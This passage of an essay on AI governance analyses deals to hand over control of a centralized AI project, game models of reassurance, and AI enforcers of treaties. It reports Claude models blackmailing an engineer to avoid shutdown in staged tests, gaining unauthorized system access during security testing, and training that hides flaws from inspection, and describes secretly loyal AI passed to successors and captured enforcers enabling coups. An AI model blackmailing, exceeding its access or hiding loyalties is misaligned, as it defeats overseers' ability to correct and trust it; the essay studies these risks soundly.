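The 92 percent figure depends heavily on how much states value having everything. In a simpler example in the same paper, Moorhouse measures value by the square root of resources, which makes states somewhat less cautious. Under that rule, the leading state in the US–China example would refuse an even split if its odds of winning were above about 70 percent. If it valued every unit equally, it would refuse as soon as it was ahead at all. The figure also depends on the penalty for losing. With the original logarithmic rule, it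 would fall from 92 to about 85 percent if the loser kept 100 units instead of 1. Nobody knows which of these rules describes an actual president or general secretary, and the same person might follow different rules for money and for security.

On the other hand, the deal can survive considerable overconfidence. Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree about the odds, but the deal doesn't require this. Suppose each side is convinced that it has a 90 percent chance of winning. Each would still accept as few as 3,981 units, so both would accept an even split. The deal becomes impossible only when each side thinks its chances are above about 92 percent.

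Signing early means choosing the terms before anyone knows much about the world they will apply to. Moorhouse summarized his paper in a forum post, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026). One reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested that the parties could avoid this problem by agreeing only on general principles and trusting smarter and wiser future actors to interpret them fairly. For a handover, they might settle early who will decide and what they owe each other, and leave the details until later. This fits MacAskill's preference for interim terms. But a rival can check a transfer of keys on a fixed date much more easily than it can check that somebody will be fair.

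### AI as the missing enforcer

Moorhouse's example shows why both sides would want a deal, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, which is that they can't trust each other to keep it. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 post that its author labels speculative, argues that AI could supply that trust. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens an established one. The post credits Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps.

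Groups of states have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they gave control of military force to a federal government. Rival great powers have never done this, but the post suggests that they might trust an AI if they had strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules.

On this view, competition for control of the future could end in two ways. One actor might outgrow the rest. Otherwise, if nobody is sure who would win, everyone would have reason to let AI systems negotiate a settlement and to give up military force in return for the best terms available. This works only if the AI systems can construct such a settlement and people trust them to do so.

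One obvious difficulty with constructing a binding handover is that nobody can tell how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights, and someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained model. The post replies that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. If the alternative is war or defeat within months, they may accept considerable doubt. Advanced AI systems could also produce better evidence than diplomats can, for example by inspecting one another's weights or training a successor together.

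Its reply to doubts about trust is that armies and economies will become increasingly automated anyway. It is hard to imagine a president handing an army to an AI version of the United Nations, but by the time anyone proposes the settlement, leaders may already rely on AI to run their most important functions. Those same systems would be explaining to them why the deal is a good one. That makes leaders more likely to trust the settlement without giving them better reason to, because a leader who relies on an AI for advice about whether to trust AI isn't getting an independent opinion. Leaders who trust their own country's systems also have no particular reason to trust a rival's, or one that both countries built.

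A commenter on the post warns that as the stakes rise, each side may find the risk of losing intolerable, and the situation may "end in fire" before anyone reaches a deal. The commenter wants to know whether AI will improve people's ability to coordinate faster than it increases the danger of someone taking everything.

In Moorhouse's example, higher stakes favour a deal. If the winner got a million units instead of 10,000, the gamble at even odds would be worth 1,000 units to each side, and an even split would be worth 500,000. Sharing would then be worth 500 times the least each would accept, up from 50 times. But the example has no option to attack, and it assumes that a deal will hold. Until an enforcer exists, higher stakes also make it more urgent for a declining state to fight while it still can. The post acknowledges part of this, saying that faster change makes commitment problems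 worse, that a settlement could be slow to build and verify, and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

So the third premise may be true of AI in general but not hold when it is needed. A believable prospect of an enforcer might help. A rival that expects a fair and binding deal next year has some reason not to attack this year, as long as it won't lose all its bargaining power while it waits.

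### Would a confident leader sign?

Others most need a promise from the state that is nearly sure of winning, which has the least to gain from making one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an extra processor that could prove or restrict how their owners use them. They also model when two powers would keep to an agreement about AI, and use the model to examine whether a leader would join one.

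In the model, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race outside the agreement is worth more than 1, and losing it is worth nothing. The race might also end in a catastrophe that ruins both, such as a war or a loss of control over the AI, and that is worth nothing too. A state prefers the agreement if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning might be worth up to 1.5, and that the chance of catastrophe might be at least 10 percent. With values of 1.5 and 10 percent, a state will prefer the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 74 percent. They say that even a leader with an 80 percent chance might join, given plausible values. With these figures, however, that leader would refuse, because competing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly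 more than the agreement. It would join if it valued winning a little less or put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. In a survey they cite, the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, and higher still if the count included lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war.

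Fear of catastrophe can give the leader a strong reason to share power. In Moorhouse's example, having everything is worth only about 8 percent more to the leader than having half. If racing also carried a risk above 7.5 percent of leaving the leader with 1 unit, the leader should accept an even split, even if it were otherwise certain to win.

This also helps explain why writers disagree about how strong an enforcer has to be. *Against racing to AGI* argues that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps sensitive to rather small violations. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the threat of conflict might be enough once political leaders understood how dangerous an arms race was for everyone. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is above one third, cheating is never worthwhile, however good the cheater's chances of winning. If the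 risk is 5 percent, cheating is worthwhile for anyone with better than a 70 percent chance of winning. The two papers might both be right if they describe leaders with different beliefs about the risk.

This argument is weaker when the leader is so far ahead that it doesn't have to race. Aarne and Petrie note that such a leader could give up some of its lead to make its development safer, which would make defecting attractive again. A confident leader might therefore go slowly without promising anything. That would achieve the aim of the fifth premise but leave everyone else exposed to domination. The leaders most likely to sign are those that fear losing or can't slow down unless others do too.

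Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions that states that are behind could offer to make the agreement worth more to the leader. They also distinguish two kinds of promise the leader could make. A balance-of-power guarantee commits the leader to not getting too far ahead, for instance by sharing its models or giving others a veto. A sovereignty guarantee lets it get ahead but commits it to not threatening other states, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Leaders would much prefer the second kind. States that are behind should be wary of it, because by the time someone invents a weapon that the guarantee doesn't cover, they may be too weak to object.

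MacAskill's treaty mostly offers non-members sovereignty guarantees, whereas a handover to a wider set of governments would come closer to a balance-of-power guarantee. He deals with American reluctance largely by asking less of the United States. He argues that other countries' threats might not need to be very credible, because the demands on the United States aren't particularly onerous and it would still control the vast majority of what happened. He may well be right about American politics, but if so, the treaty is easy to sign partly because it gives other states so little control, which also makes it less reassuring to them.

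Michael Dickens, another reader who replied to finm, doubts that the United States and China should use their willingness to cooperate on this. If they could agree about superintelligence, he would much prefer them to agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. A ban wouldn't require a leader to give up power it already held, but it would still need a way to catch cheats. It would also have to last until somebody had solved the safety problem, which could take much longer than a five-year interim period.

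If the powers do go ahead, timing will be a problem. The leader is likely to accept a fair handover only while it is unsure of winning, but the AI that could best enforce one may not exist until that uncertainty has gone. Moorhouse acknowledges that an early deal would have to rely on relatively untested monitoring and enforcement methods. The weaker states could start with split keys, off-switches and chips held abroad, none of which needs a trustworthy AI, but they would have to demand them early. Aarne and Petrie expect states that are falling behind to press for balance-of-power guarantees while they still have military and economic leverage, and MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they begin talks with the United States.

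## The case that no promise survives overwhelming power

A coalition that wins good terms early still has to hold the host to them later, when the host may no longer need anything from it. Sceptics think this is hopeless, because a promise binds a state only while breaking it would hurt it more than keeping it. A decisive strategic advantage lets its holder escape or ignore nearly every penalty that others can impose.

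Patell and Guest work through this argument in detail, although they end up more hopeful than the sceptics. They study restraint, a narrower promise than a handover of power. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could threaten the survival of other states. Patell and Guest call this "trampling" and ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't do it.

A government could keep a promise of restraint by leaving other countries' sovereignty alone, even if it held on to its AI, grew far richer than everyone else and stayed on top for centuries. A handover would require its leaders to give up that position, which some would find very hard even if they found restraint easy. A president with no wish to harm China might sincerely believe that the council due to take over the AI would be reckless with it, or that a worse government would capture the council. If nobody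 can make a promise of restraint credible, the same methods would probably fail for a handover, and even if they worked for restraint, they would solve only part of the handover problem.

### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

A penalty has to deter the state that will exist after the victory, and that state will be much richer and stronger than the one that signed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A $1 trillion fine equals about twelve days of output for an economy that produces $30 trillion a year. If AI made that economy fifty times larger, the same fine would equal about six hours.

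Losing trade and allies may not deter a state with overwhelming power either, though Patell and Guest think the loss would still matter somewhat. A country that tramples others becomes a tyrant when it could have been a rich and admired leader, and some governments would mind that a good deal. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough by itself to deter them.

They also describe a type shift problem. In models of signalling, a state's "type" is whatever others can't observe about it, which here means how much its leaders would want to dominate everyone else. The type usually stays fixed in these models, but governments lose elections, and people change their minds about power as they come closer to having it. A rival could trust the president who signed the promise and still fear her successor, or fear the same president five years later. Past conduct doesn't help much, because no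 official has ever held power on this scale and even honest leaders can't be sure how they would behave with it.

### A game of reassurance

Patell and Guest turn these problems into a game between two states, adapting models by Fearon and Powell. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and State B fears it. A's leaders are first randomly assigned to be restrained or aggressive. A knows which, but B knows only the odds. A then chooses how costly a signal to send. B sees the signal and either attacks at once, which ends the game, or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and either dominates B or leaves it alone.

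To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 0 to both sides and a war now is worth -20 to each. Domination by A is worth -100 to B, so B would rather fight than submit. It is worth 100 to aggressive leaders in A and 0 to restrained ones. Suppose also that B will attack unless the signal reassures it.

A could try publicly burning some of its own wealth, a sunk cost that it can't recover whatever it does next. Restrained leaders would burn up to 20, because avoiding the war saves them 20. Aggressive leaders would burn up to 120, because avoiding the war saves them 20 and also lets them go on to win the 100. Any amount large enough to deter aggressive leaders would also deter restrained ones, so B learns nothing from the burning.

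In an ordinary crisis, a state can show that it cares about the dispute by paying to mobilize its troops, since a state that didn't care wouldn't go to the expense. Sunk costs like this don't work for reassurance, because the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from looking harmless, and so the most reason to pay them. The same is true of costs that a state must pay later however it behaves, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

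A penalty that applies only if A breaks its word is more promising. Political scientists call this tying hands. An honest state never incurs the penalty, so it can agree to an enormous one.

| What A does | Result for restrained leaders | Result for aggressive leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal, so B attacks | −20 | −20 |
| Burns 15, and B waits | −15 | 85, by dominating B |
| Accepts a penalty of 60, and B waits | 0 | 40, by dominating B |
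| Accepts a penalty of 110, and B waits | 0 | 0, by leaving B alone |

With a penalty of 60, aggressive leaders sign, wait for their advantage and then dominate B anyway. With a penalty of 110, they would lose 10 by dominating B, so they leave it alone. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Both kinds of leader accept the penalty, so B still can't tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know because neither would dominate it.

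Even that may not be enough if aggressive leaders are afraid to leave their advantage unused, since they may expect B to build its own AI later and threaten them with it. If they rate that prospect at −30, they will break the promise and accept the penalty of 110, because losing 10 is better than losing 30. If the penalty rises to 125, they won't sign at all, because they would lose at least 25 by signing and only 20 in a war. B can then trust any leaders who sign, but it still has to fight those who refuse. Leaders who promise a handover have more reason for this fear than leaders who promise only restraint, because a handover gives the AI directly to other people.

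A deposit that A gets back for good behaviour must also be at least as large as the gain from domination. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on voters or trading partners wanting to punish A. But in this game A also forfeits the deposit if B attacks anyway, so a host could face a war and lose its deposit as well.

The game can also show what happens when leaders change. With the penalty of 125, B sees the signature and knows that A's present leaders are restrained. But they might turn aggressive before the advantage arrives, or lose an election to people who already are. The new leaders would then dominate B and pay the penalty, since losing 25 is still better than losing 30. B will wait only if

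chance of such a change × cost of being dominated ≤ cost of war.

Here that means a chance of at most 20 percent. If the risk is 5 percent a year, the total is about 19 percent over four years and nearly 23 percent over five, so B can wait four years but not five. If the wait is five years, B might attack even leaders it trusts completely. A penalty above 130 would deter the new leaders too, unless they wanted domination more than the treaty's drafters had allowed for.

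This is an argument for a short interim period, because a handover stays exposed to a change of leaders until its last day.

In some ways, the game makes it harder for A to reassure its adversaries than it would be in reality. It assumes that the advantage will arrive and be total, whereas real adversaries would be unsure of both and would need less reassurance. It also treats A as a single person. Leaders who want to dominate the world may need help from people who don't, and laws can make that help harder to get.

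### The limits of ordinary law

Patell and Guest suggest measures the United States could take without new technology. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, hold regular talks so that rivals can judge each new set of leaders, and give Congress more control over the use of force. They don't expect any one of these to be enough, but think several together might be.

A rival that read American laws and proposals on the use of force closely would find them a poor safeguard against a secret first strike. A 2014 bill to reform war powers, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike by AI might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. The rules on covert action leave another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can limit notice of an operation to eight members of Congress.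 The president can then keep the wider intelligence committees uninformed for longer by declaring that the circumstances persist.

Congress could close such gaps, and a broken promise would then have more serious consequences at home. But new rules could also frighten rivals. If Congress suddenly wrote special procedures for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were coming.

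All these measures still work by raising the price of a breach. If the gain from domination is large enough, leaders will pay it.

### Removing the choice

Foreclosure guarantees avoid this problem by removing the ability to break a promise. In the game, they delete A's last move, so A can't dominate no matter how much it would gain or whether its leaders have changed. Such a guarantee would solve both the power shift and type shift problems.

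One example is the engineer Eric Drexler's "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. According to Patell and Guest, rivals would have to be sure that the restriction was real and that the owner wasn't building unrestricted replacements. The restricted weapons would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal. And they would have to be hard to fool, because their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would have a reason to argue for triggers that it secretly knew how to fake.

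A limit on location is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its location. A treaty might, for example, require the host's robots to stop working inside the sites that the council is due to take over. The locks that prevent unauthorized firing of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, though they restrain individuals and not the state that owns the weapons.

The guarantee could limit what the AI itself can do or what it is willing to do. Removing abilities is awkward for a handover because the skills that would help leaders stay in power, such as running data centres and doing research, are largely the ones the council expects to inherit. So the guarantee would have to depend mostly on the AI refusing to help leaders keep power, perhaps with split keys as well.

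A guarantee based on refusal holds only if the AI reliably refuses, no other system exists that might comply, and every later system inherits the restriction.

Inspectors may have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country to rule out a second system in a hidden data centre. They would also have to check that nobody had retrained the AI since they tested it. Both kinds of inspection are intrusive, and a host that wants to protect its technical secrets will resist them.

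Even a perfect guarantee about AI might not cover what the AI invents. Over several years, a project's AI could help design drones, sensors and missiles without breaking a treaty. The leaders could then hand over the AI on time and keep the weapons. Patell and Guest raise this problem for restraint, and point out that banning every invention with a possible military use would also block much useful science. A handover treaty would have to specify who gets both the inventions and the AI.

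### How firmly developers can fix an AI's behaviour

An AI that enforces a handover would face its most important test on a day nobody could rehearse exactly. The leaders would have reasons for staying that the drafters hadn't thought of, and might have spent months preparing them. Enforcement would therefore depend on whether the AI's training carries over to situations unlike those in its training data.

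Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer some encouraging evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, where a model working on its own could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training an older model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 percent.

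Kutasov and colleagues got a more useful result by training a model on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This matched the best results from the staged dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, together with stories about AI behaving admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

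For a treaty, this suggests teaching an AI why the handover matters, as well as training it on examples of handovers. An AI that understood the purpose of a deadline might respond better to an unforeseen excuse for missing it.

The same experiments should worry a treaty inspector. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged dilemmas, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test can hide a problem without doing much to fix it. A host that wanted its AI to pass inspection would be strongly tempted to train it this way.

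An older Claude model behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If changing a name can weaken the effect of an AI's training, leaders looking for a way around a treaty could easily try that first.

Inspectors may also need to examine the early stages of an AI's training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that models given identical final training could end up with different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. This might help a government that wanted to train its AI to respect sovereignty, but a rival who inspected only the last stage of training could miss the documents that shaped the AI's values.

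Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less optimistic account of the field from inside the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking the results is also getting harder, because researchers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team is putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

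These accounts are compatible. Developers have found training that carries over better than what they used before, but it still fails in ways they can't reliably predict or detect. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out situations in which a model would choose catastrophic action. They also did most of their experiments on older and smaller models, whereas an enforcer would have to be among the most capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) similarly calls most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

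Some failures have already happened outside fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security testing. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and in some cases a faulty setup had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either fault would be serious in an AI that enforces a treaty. For example, an AI prone to motivated reasoning shouldn't decide whether an emergency excuses its own government from complying.

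A 3 percent failure rate that might be tolerable in a device people could correct afterwards is much less tolerable in one that has only one chance to work, against the most powerful government in the world.

### Restrictions that have to be inherited

The best AI at the start of an interim period may be obsolete by the end of it, so every new generation would have to refuse to help build an unrestricted successor. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing this restriction on intact, the restriction has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten generations. At 95 percent, the chance falls to about 60 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but an intelligence explosion could fit many generations into a short interim period.

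There is some evidence that AI could do part of the technical work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. It improved the scores for all ten without reducing the models' other abilities. However, Anthropic still describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging, and a restriction that appears to hold on a benchmark may fail in a crisis. Leaders could also use the same skill to remove a restriction, and the promise would then depend again on whether the AI refused.

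A permanent restriction is itself dangerous, because if an AI refuses to build successors with different goals, its developers are less able to correct it when its own goals turn out to be wrong. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in a bad or malicious principle. A handover needs the restriction only temporarily, so its drafters could have the restriction end when the council confirms that it has control. If the restriction ended on a fixed date instead, the leaders could wait until then.

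### A company tries to limit a government

Someone has to install the restriction and keep it in place when the government objects. Private companies build the AI, but Patell and Guest concentrate on the American government because its armed forces would do any trampling. A recent dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a small test of whether AI companies could restrain the government that buys from them.

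Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the second day. On March 3 he formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

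Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to see a risk in Anthropic's refusal, and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

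That reasoning bears directly on handover devices, since many are designed to make AI stop working when its government wants it to continue. A defence ministry could reasonably regard these as defects, because an enemy might trigger the device or the AI might misjudge a real emergency.

The law remains unsettled. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

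This episode gives sceptics a good deal of support. The government could stop buying Anthropic's product and punish the company without having to defeat its restrictions technically. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the game's terms, the penalty fell on the party trying to constrain the government. Anthropic still kept to its limits, and one court took its side, so a company can openly refuse a government and survive, at least for a time.

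The dispute differs from a handover because Anthropic wrote its limits itself, and many people would object to a private company deciding what an elected government's army may do. A handover commitment could have the authority of a treaty or a law. It would then be unlawful for leaders to stay past the deadline, so a contract that allowed "any lawful use" wouldn't permit it. The leaders could still try to change the law or interpret it to suit themselves.

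Builders inside a centralized project would have more leverage than Anthropic had, because the government would have no other frontier developer to turn to and couldn't replace their AI in 180 days. But if the government controlled the data centres and the weights, it could dismiss the builders and keep the AI. It couldn't dismiss foreign governments that held parts of the key or housed some of the chips, and they could refuse to cooperate, provided it had let them into the arrangement while it still needed them.

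## The case that the machinery would serve permanent rule

Sceptics doubt that devices for enforcing a handover would work. Other writers worry more about what would happen if they did, because AI that could force the world's most powerful government to keep its promise might also keep a government in power against everyone's wishes.

This worry combines three claims. First, an AI system that can force leaders to give up power might also be able to force a population to accept leaders who stay. Second, someone might take control of a well-intentioned system by controlling the terms it enforces. Third, even if the handover went perfectly, building such a system might lead people to accept AI that nobody can correct. The claims need separate tests, because a safeguard against the second may do nothing about the third.

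### One recipe for a treaty and a dictatorship

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would give an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution. AI soldiers and police would obey the constitution, follow the AGI's ruling where the text is unclear, and stop anyone from building military AI that isn't loyal to the constitution. As these systems learn and change, the dominant power would check them against stored copies of the original AGI.

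Two countries could use almost the same method to bind themselves to a treaty. They would also need to verify that all military and police AI in both countries followed it.

The recipe works for any constitution, whether it requires leaders to leave after five years or forbids anyone to remove them. Patell and Guest therefore warn about locking in malicious principles. The post that proposed ending Thucydides traps with AI includes a similar warning that a settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties agreed on it, and could lock in any bad goals they had.

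Rulers have so far needed other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states extended political rights and public education partly because they depended on educated workers and motivated soldiers, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrained the worst abuses. AI workers and soldiers would weaken both restraints. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that perfect enforcement by AI would end civil disobedience, which has been one way of resisting unjust laws. Forethought's essay predicts that most of the beings in such a future will be AI. A regime could design them to support the regime, so in the long run a dictator might not need to watch people closely.

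But enforcing a handover is a much smaller job than protecting a dictator. The enforcer has to keep a few leaders out of a limited number of data centres, around a date that everyone knows, until a council takes over. A dictator's enforcer would have to control millions of people for decades, so a force that can enforce a handover may not be able to protect a dictator.

That difference might not last. Forethought's paper on lock-in points out that a society could do the initial work needed for stability for ordinary reasons, such as to enforce international agreements centrally or to vet its most important AI systems continuously. Making the arrangement last many times longer could then take little extra effort, although other burdens might grow. No one would have to decide at the start what to lock in. A government could begin with a few decades of stability and extend it as its confidence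 grew, so an enforcer built for a five-year interim period might be the first step toward a permanent one.

This kind of stability can still leave room for voting, and a handover treaty might leave that room if the council that received the power had to answer to voters or to a wide set of governments. The dual-use claim is therefore true of the technology, but we can't infer from it who would end up using it.

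### Capturing the enforcer

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, study how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a state. They think this could happen in established democracies, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects. They describe three routes to a coup, each of which could also be used to prevent a promised handover of power.

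One route is AI that is openly loyal to leaders. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. The robots needn't make up the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

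A handover enforcer would have the same flaw if it answered to both a treaty and the host government. Leaders who wanted to stay in power might not need to change its goals, because they could try to convince it that the council had already taken over. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems may know much less about current events than people do, and that someone could lie to them or train them on false claims.

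Secret loyalty is harder to guard against. The head of a project could secretly order its AI workers to make the next generation of AI loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until loyal AI was running the army. In another of the scenarios, the head of a centralized American project does this because he fears what the Pentagon will do with his technology. Later, when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

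An AI secretly loyal to the project's leaders could carry out a handover on time. The council would receive the keys and the data centres, but the AI would still serve the former leaders. An enforcer that checked only who held the keys would count the handover as a success.

Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. They expected it to become easier once AI could do the work. Detection methods should also improve, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the project they inspect.

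Leaders with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, find loopholes in the constitution or design weapons. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, inspectors whose tools were four months old might have little chance of finding anything the leaders wanted to hide.

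A centralized project makes all of this worse. When several developers have similar abilities, one developer's AI can check another's. If one project has a long lead, nobody outside it understands the latest ways of hiding a loyalty in an AI, and any AI the project uses to audit itself may share that loyalty. The army also depends on a single supplier. Centralization is the reason for promising a handover, but it also removes the independent experts who could best tell whether the promise was genuine.

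Tampering with an enforcer is most useful before the governments seal it, because in Forethought's design later systems have to match the original AGI. If someone had altered that original, the safeguards would work for them, since the stored copies would preserve the alteration and the regular checks would restore it whenever a working system drifted away from it.

### Deals among leaders

Leaders could also capture an enforcer openly, by agreeing with one another. The post on Thucydides traps describes AI systems loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries. The leaders of the great powers could then take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. More generally, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that commitment devices can improve cooperation within a group at the expense of those outside it.

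Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders controlled only one country, outside powers could prevent them from locking in their rule, unless the countries had signed permanent treaties not to interfere with each other. A handover treaty could create the same problem, because much of what it offers rivals is respect for their sovereignty. An enforcer that protected every signatory's borders would also protect governments that their own citizens wanted to remove, and it would rule out the kind of foreign intervention that ended Hitler's regime.

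Binding promises can also make governments easier to blackmail. A government that can't bind itself can tell an extortionist that its promise would be worthless, but one with a reliable enforcer can't. Patell and Guest worry that adversaries could use this to force unreasonable commitments on the United States. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" partly because it can enable extortion. That ability can also leave people with no recourse when a commitment turns out badly.

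These possibilities make it important who helps write the terms. A treaty negotiated only by heads of government could satisfy all of them while harming everyone else. Legislatures and opposition parties have more reason to object to a clause that keeps the present leaders in office, but they need to see the text before it is sealed.

### The conflict with keeping AI correctable

An enforcer that refuses changes to its goals is hard to correct, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralized project depends on being able to change course. Under that plan, the project's leaders should be able to quickly give up on building AGI if the evidence shows they can't do it safely, and a board with legal authority from Congress would have to approve new training runs.

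An enforcer is supposed to resist leaders who want to change it, but it may be unable to tell them apart from engineers who have found a dangerous fault. If it lets anyone who reports a fault change it, the leaders will report one, but if it lets nobody change it, a mistake in its goals may be permanent.

A compromise is to let a group of governments correct it together. Suppose nine governments share this authority and the host wants to capture the enforcer. Each of the other eight has a 20 percent chance of going along with the host. Suppose also that if the enforcer develops a real fault, each of the nine has an 80 percent chance of recognizing the fault and agreeing to the repair. If every government decides independently, these invented figures give the following results:

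| Governments that must agree to a change | Chance that the host captures the enforcer | Chance that the governments repair a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6% | 98% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 44% |

Every step that makes the enforcer harder to capture also makes it harder to fix. Requiring eight of the nine governments to agree almost rules out capture, but a real fault would go unfixed more often than not. Requiring six seems a reasonable balance unless something affects all the governments at once. If a war frightened the other eight into having an even chance each of siding with the host, the host would get six votes, including its own, 36 percent of the time.

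A short interim period makes an imperfect enforcer easier to tolerate, but this advantage disappears if the governments decide to keep the enforcer afterwards.

### Getting used to it

The normalization argument is that the first enforcer would make later ones easier to build and justify. At present, people would probably be alarmed if a government asked for an AI army that nobody could correct. The request would seem less strange if several respected governments had already built one, funded it generously and praised it for keeping the peace. Engineers would know how to build another, and the law would probably contain an exception. A president could ask for a similar system to protect the constitution, and opponents would have to explain why this one was different.

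*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes a comparable problem in ordinary administration. Before a government can responsibly use AI to make official decisions, it has to set up procedures, review criteria and records that let people check the results. A later government with illiberal aims inherits them. Because the criteria are stable, it can learn by trial and error how to get what it wants while formally following the rules. The paper predicts that, after a change of government, procedurally correct but publicly contested decisions will be more common where AI systems have a wider role. It leaves this prediction for others to test, so it supports the normalization argument only by offering a plausible mechanism.

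Precedents can also favour restraint. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader who deploys loyal AI encourages later leaders to do the same, but they point out that leaders who want to prevent future tyranny have a reason to set the opposite example. George Washington and most later presidents chose not to seek a third term. The US Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most laws, even though a simple majority could abolish it.

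Washington's decision to leave office was impressive because he had a choice. A leader who gave up control of the world's most powerful AI might set a similar example. But if a machine removes a president on schedule, later governments may learn more about how useful such machines are than about the virtue of giving up power.

### What has happened under emergency powers

Nobody has built a handover enforcer, so evidence on normalization has to come from other temporary powers. The closest match with good data is the state of emergency, which lets a government temporarily bypass ordinary constraints to deal with a serious threat. A centralized AI project would involve a similar exemption during its interim period.

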